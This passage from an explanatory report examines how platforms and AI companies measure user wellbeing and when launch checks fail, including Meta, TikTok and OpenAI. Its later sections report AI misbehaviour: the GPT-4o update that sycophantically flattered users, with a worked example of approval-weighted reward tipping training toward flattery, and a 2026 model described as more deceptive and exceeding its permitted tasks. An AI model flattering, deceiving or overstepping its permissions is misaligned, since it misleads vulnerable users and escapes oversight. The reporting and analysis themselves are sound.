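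Whether people say they are likely to return may depend more on the person than on the video, since people who open the app every day can truthfully say yes whatever they have just watched. Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest improved retention on Reels, even though answers about interests did not help to predict who would return. A question that predicts retention well is therefore not necessarily the best one to use in ranking to improve retention.

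Companies can also choose the wording that gives the answer they want. Several platforms tried questions until they found ones that agreed with their existing quality measures, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an innocuous question can help justify a more controversial decision to demote content. But users' answers are weak independent support for that decision if the company chose the question because the answers matched its existing measures.

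### Approving of content and being well served by it

Users' satisfaction with content does not show that it was good for them. This is true even if survey answers directly reflect users' true satisfaction, which is how *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on ranking videos with questionnaire answers, treats them. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A person who believes a false health claim has no reason to rate the video low, and a more persuasive falsehood may get a higher rating. For news and information, YouTube therefore also uses human evaluators, whose judgements can override satisfaction scores.

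Loyal fans cause a similar problem. They tend to give very positive survey answers about their favourite stars, including stars whose videos trouble advertisers and critics, according to Fortune (2019). A high rating from people who already chose to follow a channel is weak evidence of how others would respond to it.

What people say they want can also differ from what they watch. In *CLEAR* (2026), Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of the others, but they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds. Instagram did not assign these videos at random, so the differences may come from the videos themselves, but a ranking team would still draw different conclusions from likes than from skips.

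### What behaviour did not show

Usage data can show that someone spends three hours a day on Facebook but not that they lose sleep over it. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) combined a survey of 20,000 users with data on their activity. People who felt their use was a problem were more likely to be younger, male and going through a major life event. The study is observational, so it cannot show whether Facebook caused the problem.

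Meta also ran a continuing survey called TRIPS (tracking reach of integrity problems survey), which asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Software that detects harassment can miss context, and the same remark can be harmless from a friend but threatening from someone else. In a 2020 comparison with a holdout, Instagram found that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe but no less common, an improvement that a count of incidents would not have shown.

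Users' behaviour can even contradict what they say they want. Meta reports that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content. In 2019, Facebook's score in the American Customer Satisfaction Index fell 6% to 63 while its active users and advertising revenue rose, according to MarTech. The survey had no control group, so it cannot identify the cause of the fall, but it shows that growing use is poor evidence of growing satisfaction.

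Even a user's choice of settings is hard to interpret. On Instagram, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn on the option themselves, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure alone measures how many people prefer to see likes. Cunningham and colleagues take both figures from an internal Meta document quoted in a court case.

### Surveys about chatbots

Chatbot companies use a version of item-level prediction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Meta, trained a model on users' reactions to predict whether an answer would get a "love" reaction, and used its predictions as a signal for training the chatbot. They describe such feedback as sparse and sometimes adversarial. It also comes from people who chose to react, so it lacks the random sampling that makes an in-feed survey useful.

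OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* studied how a chatbot affects people's lives. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million interactions automatically and surveyed some users about how they felt towards ChatGPT. Emotional conversations were rare overall and made up a large share of use only for a small group of heavy voice-mode users. These users were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warn that averaging over all users may hide effects concentrated in so few people.

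The MIT team also ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questions about loneliness, social contact and dependence on the chatbot. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. But if the trial split participants equally among these three versions, a comparison of two of them had 80% power only for effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect that ranking changes usually have on well-being. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more.

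## Harms that a comparison of users cannot show

Guardrails, holdouts, surrogate indices and user-level surveys all rely on the average difference between users who got a change and users who did not. That difference can be close to zero even when a change does serious harm, if the harm reaches both groups or falls on very few people. It can also look good even when users are worse off, because people may keep using a product for reasons other than liking it.

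### Effects that reach both groups

Before a launch, a company wants to know:

effect of launching = average outcome if everyone has the change − average outcome if nobody has it

An A/B test measures the gap between two groups on the same platform. This gap equals the effect of giving the change to everyone rather than no one only if no one's outcome depends on which group other people are in. In *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), Facebook's Karrer, Shi and colleagues call a failure of this condition interference, and it can make a change look better or worse than it is. They give the example of a delivery service testing a change that gets the treatment group to order faster. This leaves fewer drivers for the control group, so the change looks good partly because it made the control group's service worse.

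Friends can also pass an effect on to the control group. If a photo filter leads half of the teenagers in a school to post retouched pictures, retouching may become normal for the other half too.

Publishers and creators spread effects even more widely because they serve everyone. Suppose a new ranking gives sensational stories 20% more readers among the people who have it:

1. The company tests the ranking on 1% of users. A publisher's sensational stories gain only 0.2% more readers overall, so the publisher notices nothing and keeps writing what it wrote before.
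2. The test shows a small drop in satisfaction, from 70% to 69%, because users see the existing stories in a worse order. The company decides that this is acceptable and launches.
3. Sensational stories now gain the full 20%. Over the next year, publishers produce more of them.
4. The company has kept a holdout on the old ranking, but the holdout's feed draws on the same stories. Satisfaction falls by another 8 points in both groups.

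| Comparison | Old ranking | New ranking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week test | 70% | 69% | −1 point |
| Holdout a year after launch | 62% | 61% | −1 point |

The launch lowered satisfaction by 9 points, from 70% to 61%. The holdout measures a loss of 1 point, which appears to confirm the original test. The company can see that satisfaction has fallen since last year, but it can't tell from these comparisons whether the ranking, the news or a competitor caused the fall.

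Facebook's 2018 well-being survey found no effect from the "meaningful social interactions" ranking, but it could have missed harm that reached both groups. If publishers responded to the ranking by posting more divisive material, users in both groups could have seen it. Cunningham and colleagues report that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking in ways that individual-level experiments do not capture, but do not give the size of these effects.

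A small test can hide benefits for the same reason. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that a good change can look weak in such a test because too few people have it for creators to adapt or for posts to go viral. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music, reports that when a change shows people more new songs, the rest of the recommendation system also adapts, which can amplify the effect or cancel it.

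In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a field experiment on a short-video platform in which promoting certain content raised late-night use by 14.75%. The increase lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. They attribute this to the recommender, which used data from the promotion to raise its estimate of people's demand for that content above what their ordinary behaviour had suggested. If the recommender also used the higher estimate for the control group, the full effect was larger than the measured one.

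### Assigning clusters, countries or creators

In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) proposed addressing interference by dividing a social network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, then giving everyone in a cluster the same version.

This matters most for features that people use together. In a test on 1% of individual users, someone with 200 friends has about two who can use the new feature with them. If 60% of that person's friends are in the same cluster, a cluster test raises the number to about 120, much closer to a full launch.

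Facebook's system runs both kinds of test side by side, assigning individuals in one part of the population and whole clusters in another. Without interference, the two parts should give the same estimate apart from chance, so a clear gap between them is evidence of interference. Karrer and colleagues report two experiments in which the system detected substantial network effects.

Clusters reduce statistical power because people in the same cluster resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. For clusters of equal size, the standard approximation is:

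users needed = usual number × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of users in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same cluster. Suppose an ordinary test needs 100,000 users per group and ρ is 0.01. The test then needs about 200,000 users per group with clusters of 100 people, and about 1.1 million with clusters of 1,000. Larger clusters keep more of the interference within each cluster but require more users, and Karrer and colleagues acknowledge that the added noise can outweigh the reduction in bias. They recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for differences between clusters. LinkedIn builds each cluster around one member and that member's contacts, and *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a better way to form these clusters increased the sample size five-fold.

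Assigning users in clusters of friends does little to isolate effects involving publishers, since a national newspaper has readers in every cluster. A company could instead assign whole countries, which *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes as relying on the hope that few links cross borders. This works better for a local newspaper than for an international music star. It also leaves very few units to compare. Suppose a company gives a change to ten countries and withholds it from ten others, and the normal drift in retention varies between countries with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The smallest effect the company can detect with 80% power is about 1.3 points, even if every country has 100 million users.

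A company can also assign creators to test groups. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) explains that a test that splits only the viewers cannot measure effects on creators, because both groups of viewers watch the same creators. Splitting only the creators can mislead too, because they compete for the same viewers. Suppose a boost raises views from 100 to 110 for each creator in one half by taking ten views from each creator in the other half. The test shows a gain of 22% (110 against 90), but if every creator gets the boost and viewers have no more time to watch, the gain is zero.

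To avoid this, some platforms isolate both sides. They put a random share of creators and the same share of viewers in the treatment group, do the same for the control group, and show viewers only videos by creators in their own group. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much this design itself reduces viewing at Snap, which owns Snapchat, by running it without testing any other change. When they kept 10% of viewers in a group and cut its share of creators from 70% to 10%, viewing time on new content from unfamiliar creators fell by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

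Viewing time falls because the best video among a few candidates is usually worse than the best among many. How much worse depends on how common outstanding matches are. If p is the share of creators that remains and n is the number of candidate videos, Shen and colleagues derive these approximations for the loss in the quality of the best match:

- exponential tail, where outstanding matches are very rare: loss = ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)
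- heavy tail, where they are less rare: loss = 1 − p^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail

If a group keeps 10% of creators, the first formula gives a loss of 16% with a million videos and 11% with a billion. The second formula, with α at 10, gives a loss of 21% in both cases, so having more videos does not reduce the loss. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with a heavy tail, though they come from only two experiments on one platform.

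Both groups lose the same share of creators, so much of the effect of this loss cancels out when the company compares them. But the comparison still measures how the change performs on a platform with worse recommendations than the real one. Isolating the groups also does not speed up creators' decisions. If creators take a year to change what they make, a two-week test will miss that response, however well it separates the groups.

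### Harm concentrated in a few people

Suppose a change makes 0.1% of users much more likely to leave, raising their rate of departure by 10 percentage points, and has no effect on anyone else. Average retention falls by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points. If 60% of users normally stay, the number needed to detect this with 80% power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (0.6 × 0.4) / 0.0001² ≈ 377 million users per group

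Few services have enough users for such a test. On a platform with a billion users, the change affects a million people and drives away 100,000 of them.

If the company knew who these people were and they had the same baseline retention, it could compare them directly. Detecting a 10-point effect takes only about 377 of them per group, and an ordinary test with 377,000 users per group would contain that many. In general, if a share f of users is affected and detecting the effect among them takes k people per group, the test needs:

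- k / f² users per group if it measures only the overall average;
- k / f users per group if it can pick out the affected people.

Even a rough guess about who is affected can reduce the number of users the test needs. If the company can identify a subset that makes up 1% of users and contains everyone affected, the effect within it is 1 point. The test then needs about 3.8 million users per group, a hundredth of the original number.

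Checking many subgroups creates false alarms, just as checking many guardrails does. A Bonferroni correction for 100 subgroups raises the number of affected people needed per group from 377 to about 900. That increase is manageable if one of the 100 subgroups happens to match the people at risk.

Platforms disagree about how often subgroups respond differently. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several said they frequently see large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users. Others found that most ranking changes had fairly similar proportional effects across groups. The participants did not settle this disagreement with data. Platforms can also only notice differences between groups they have thought to compare.

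A change that affects everyone by the same proportion can still harm some people more than others. If it increases everyone's exposure to misinformation by 10%, a person who saw one such post a week now sees 1.1, while a person who saw 50 now sees 55. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that older and more conservative people may already have more misinformation in their feeds.

A tail metric tracks the most exposed users without the company having to identify them in advance. Suppose 95% of users watch ten diet videos a month and 5% watch 40. A change to the platform lowers the larger group's figure to nine and raises the smaller group's to 59. The average across all users stays at 11.5, but the average for the top 5% rises by almost half. YouTube has used this idea. A 2021 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite describes a change to its recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy"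 content watched by the most exposed 5% of users.

A comparison of users can miss a harm if the company measures the wrong thing. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people who watch many of them but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder who watches only a few. A platform usually doesn't know who has an eating disorder, and finding out would mean collecting or inferring sensitive medical information.

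### When retention is a poor goal

Even a perfect measurement of long-term retention would show only that people keep using a service. They may find it useful, use it out of habit, or stay because everyone they know is on it. Economists have tried to separate these reasons by paying people to stop using a service.

#### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users in the United States before the 2018 midterm elections and asked what payment they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and offered them $102 to deactivate. More than 90% of this treatment group complied, and fewer than 2% of participants failed to complete the final survey.

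Deactivating Facebook freed an average of an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but knowledge of the news also fell, by 0.19. Several weeks after the experiment, the treatment group still used the Facebook app 22% less than the control group. About 80% of the treatment group agreed that deactivation had been good for them.

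A company whose main metric is retention or time spent would record that 22% as a loss. A product change with the same effects would fail the usual launch rules.

People's choices about money suggest the opposite. In a sample weighted to resemble American users, the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Going without it for four weeks lowered the amount people wanted for giving it up another four weeks by at most 14%. If Facebook made them worse off, it is odd that they still wanted so much money to stay away. Allcott and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, since neither survey answers nor prices are a complete measure of welfare.

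The experiment also took individuals off Facebook while their friends stayed, so the result may not hold if many people leave together. It tested the whole product at once, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticises average effects of deactivation as too broad to show engineers or regulators what to change.

#### Habit and self-control

Long experiments are meant to detect lasting effects, but an effect can last because a habit has formed. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

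| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| While payments lasted | 56 minutes |
| Weeks 1–3 after payments ended | 19 minutes |
| Weeks 4–6 after payments ended | 12 minutes |

If habits also form when use goes up, a feature that draws people in for three weeks could keep their use higher for several more weeks, whether or not they value the feature. In a long test, the platform would then count the habit as a lasting benefit.

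A separate treatment let people set daily time limits that they usually could not override immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who used their phones only as much as they wanted would have had no reason to restrict themselves.

The researchers used results from both treatments to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the reduction they observed with limits, because the model also counts use from habits that self-control problems build up over time. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so adding the option to a phone without that guidance would probably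 reduce use less.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its users. They also cite a newer experiment in which five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the effect found in 2018.

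The average hides large differences between participants here too. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A metric based on total minutes counts all of this time as success.

#### The collective trap

People may also stay on a platform because leaving by themselves would cut them off from others. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). In 2023, they surveyed American college students, with 371 users in the TikTok sample and 235 in the Instagram sample. They asked each person to put a price on four weeks of deactivation in three situations. As in the survey of Facebook users with and without ads, a random draw could turn the answers into real payments.

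| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent deactivates | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The respondent deactivates after the other participating students have been asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students deactivate, including the respondent | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users. It compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. The last row compares it with a campus where far fewer people use TikTok:

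value of using it while others do = value of the product's existence − value of being left out

For TikTok, this is −$24 − (−$79) = $55, so the average user would value being left out at −$79. By these estimates, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone deactivate. The most common reason they gave for using the platform anyway was fear of missing out. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people would not want their whole university to give up, so it is less likely that the questions themselves produced the negative values.

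The main weakness of the deactivation study is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love a platform are probably less willing to consider giving it up. Answers to a hypothetical question give some idea of the bias. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed to take part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, still a large minority.

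Respondents also gave the mass deactivation only about a 45% chance of happening, so some may have answered carelessly. But those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platform. The results still apply only to college students, and to four weeks without a platform rather than its permanent disappearance.

No retention metric can reveal such a trap. A person who stays only because their friends do looks the same in the data as one who enjoys every visit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can even raise retention by making it worse not to have an account. Suppose an app stops showing event invitations to people without an account, and more people keep their accounts as a result. An A/B test would count this as a gain.

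### People the test leaves out

The people who lose those invitations are not in the test. Many occasional users are also left out, because a test usually enrolls people when they visit. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a short experiment can miss everyone who is inactive while it runs, and that these people may respond differently.

Suppose a service has 6 million daily users and 4 million occasional users who visit once every eight weeks. A two-week test can include all the daily users but only a quarter of the occasional ones, who make up 14% of the sample but 40% of all users. If a change raises retention by 0.5 points among daily users and lowers it by 1 point among occasional users, the test shows an average gain of 0.29 points, although the average across all users is a loss of 0.1 points.

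The company can correct this by giving occasional visitors more weight, just as it weights survey answers for non-response. But no weight can represent a type of user who never appears during the test. Running the test for eight weeks would include them, but it would take longer and, on sites without logins, lose more cookies. The population can also change after the test. If a service later expands to countries where people have slower phones, its old results may not apply to the new users.

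A test that starts before users leave can count their departures, but later tests draw only on those who remain. Suppose 5% of users hate autoplaying videos and leave after a company introduces them. When the company tests louder videos a year later, the people most likely to object are missing from both groups, so the result looks better than it would have before they left. After many launches, the company is testing on people who tolerated all the previous ones. Winning back former users might require the opposite changes, but a test on current users cannot show this.

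A platform can harm people who don't use it and so don't appear in its logs, for example when someone posts a humiliating video of them. In an early version of the collective-trap study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) took the unusual step of asking non-users how much they would pay to have others deactivate their accounts. Students without an account would pay an average of $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The Instagram figure is weak evidence, since the later version of the study includes only 25 people who did not use Instagram. For TikTok, the average amount students would pay to have everyone deactivate is $24 among users alone and $43 when non-users are included. A platform that surveyed only its own users would miss this difference, even if all of them answered.

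## When the check was missing, overruled or set to protect the business

A company will stop a harmful launch only if it measures the harm, has a rule that lets the result block a release, and has someone willing to apply the rule. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT despite a warning, which it had no measurement to support. Meta and TikTok reportedly did have measurements and limits, but some of the limits restricted how far revenue or time spent could fall because of changes meant to protect users.

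### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, by scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and training it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

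Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and behaviour on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), checked its safety, had experts try it and ran a small A/B test. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too much). The company decided that the users' response outweighed the experts' doubts.

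The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

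The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, and it had just trained the model partly on those ratings. If people like being flattered, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test.

### How small changes can add up to flattery

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as follows, where w is the weight on users' approval:

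reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone. After both, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Testing the combined model can reveal this only if the test measures flattery. OpenAI tested the combined model but didn't measure flattery.

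### Two accounts of the warning

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them unnamed. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions, and the one staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns in A/B tests but does not mention this result.

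If those employees are right, a surrogate index probably would not have helped. An index based on how often people return would have counted the extra visits in HH's favour and predicted better retention.

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. One member of the team told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off.

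Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack was separate from the formal testing. The difference matters because a vague feeling that something is wrong is easier to dismiss than a specific fault. OpenAI has an interest in describing the episode as a gap in its measurements, and readers cannot check what the unnamed employees said. But in both accounts, experts had doubts and OpenAI followed the metrics instead.

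### What the rollback did not fix

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March whose answers it described as more balanced than HH's. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it introduced a new default model, GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users.

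The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not measure the harm done by HH, because it was available for only a few days and OpenAI's leaders had received emails about strange conversations as early as March. Without a control group, it is also hard to say which crises would have happened anyway.

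The cases do point to a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, as its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5, the company studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The harm was common enough for OpenAI to study in an A/B test. With a starting rate of 0.07%, a test needs about 34,000 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 10% relative increase takes over 2.3 million per group, which is still feasible for a service with 800 million weekly users. The test would depend on recognising the signs reliably, and an increase could mean that people already in distress were talking to the chatbot more.

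### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination (made-up information) and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on indirect measures or experts' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

The change in the rule matters as much as the new evaluations. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI already had some tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop launches. A sycophancy score used the same way might have shown the problem with HH but not stopped its release.

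OpenAI also proposed an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model and give direct feedback. These volunteers can describe a fault that no metric covers, but they are not a random sample, so their feedback cannot replace an A/B test.

Deciding how much weight to give expert testers' doubts is harder. If 10 of every 100 updates had a serious fault, and testers doubted eight of those and 27 of the other 90, blocking every update they doubted would stop eight bad launches and delay 27 good ones. OpenAI does not say how often its testers' doubts have proved unfounded, so the fact that they were right about HH doesn't show how reliable they are.

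A company can instead respond to a doubt with a more specific test. For HH, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same weak business plans and false claims, then counted how often each agreed. This would have delayed the launch far less than rejecting the update. Anthropic, a rival, had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about clicks or time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a good sign. It had also changed how it used feedback and begun work on measuring long-term usefulness. But it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

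That is a reasonable measure of usefulness for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it cannot distinguish that person from someone who returns every day for flattery. According to the employees, HH had scored better on it. The pressure to raise it continued. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

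### A cancelled launch in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

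The new model was less likely than the previous version to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI decided that this improvement did not make up for its faults. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

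This is evidence that OpenAI will let a behavioural fault stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that the rule from 2025 works as promised, because none of these reports connects the decision to that rule or mentions the model doing well in an A/B test. The internal tests were also alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended on given tasks, rather than A/B guardrails, which compare groups of users.

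The two faults also create different pressures. An agent that exceeds its permissions can cause an obvious incident, as happened that summer when OpenAI's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. Flattery, by contrast, can please the users it harms. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra therefore does not show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that made people return more often.

### Meta's revenue limit on action against scams

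A guardrail can also work against users. When a team tests a measure to protect them, the measure may lower revenue or time spent by working as intended, and a guardrail that limits those losses can then block it.

Reuters reported on one such limit in November 2025, in an investigation that Gulf Times also published as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. According to an internal document, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager's message suggests that the team was expected to work within it.

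According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk. If Meta lost all the revenue from every ad it blocked, the $135 million limit would allow the team to remove less than 4% of these ads by value. But Meta sells ad space by auction, so another advertiser would usually fill the gap. If the replacement paid 80% as much, Meta would lose 20 cents for each dollar of scam advertising it blocked, and the team could remove $675 million, or 19%. Revenue lost from legitimate ads blocked by mistake would also count towards the limit, so the team could remove fewer scam ads.

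Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A threshold like this reflects a judgement about the cost of mistakes. If p is the probability of fraud, a ban is worthwhile when:

p × harm from leaving a fraudster active > (1 − p) × harm from banning an honest advertiser

A 95% threshold balances the two harms if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster active. Few victims of fraud would accept that ratio. As a milder penalty, Meta charged suspects below the threshold more in ad auctions. This made their ads less competitive, but Meta earned more from the ones that still won. Stone said tests after the change found fewer reports of scams and slightly lower ad revenue.

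Meta also had targets for reducing the harm. It estimated that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned ads, and it aimed to cut this share to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The revenue limit therefore did not prevent all progress. But a limit based only on lost revenue does not reflect how much money victims would have lost to each blocked ad.

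### TikTok's limits on screen-time tools

Several American states have sued TikTok over its effects on young people. Their complaints quote internal documents that set limits on how far its tools for managing screen time could reduce use. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that TikTok's leaders told staff to keep the effect on time spent "within a reasonable threshold" and to have no effect on retention. A 2021 document allowed a dashboard that showed people how long they had spent on the app to reduce minors' time by at most 5%.

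In March 2023, TikTok introduced what it called a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers. After an hour, they saw a message telling them to enter the passcode 1234 to continue. Entering it turned the limit off for the rest of the day. Massachusetts alleges that TikTok rejected having users create their own passcode because this would make it harder to return to the app.

The figures for this tool are redacted in the state's public filing, but the Associated Press saw an unredacted complaint from Kentucky. Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. In TikTok's experiment, average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Kentucky says that TikTok had approved a much larger fall but did not make the tool more effective, according to Louisville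 Public Media (2024). The company's measures of success allegedly included public trust and media coverage, but not a reduction in teenagers' screen time.

Even a 10% fall would have left the average at about 98 minutes. In the phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, time limits cut use by 16%, and people usually could not override them immediately. The participants were adults who had help setting their limits, so teenagers on TikTok might respond differently. But a cut of the same size would have exceeded both of TikTok's thresholds.

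When a tool is meant to reduce screen time, a drop in use is the sign that it works. A large drop is still worth investigating, because it could come from a fault that locks people out. A company that wanted the tool to work would set a minimum reduction as well as a maximum. With a minimum of 5%, for example, the team would have had to redesign the 60-minute prompt after the experiment.

Limits on short-term losses can also hurt the company that sets them, as Facebook's minimal integrity holdout suggests. Users without some of the platform's protections were more active after a month but less active after two years.

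TikTok told the Associated Press that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to safety features it had introduced voluntarily. A Kentucky court has since refused to dismiss the case, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*, but the state still has to prove its claims.

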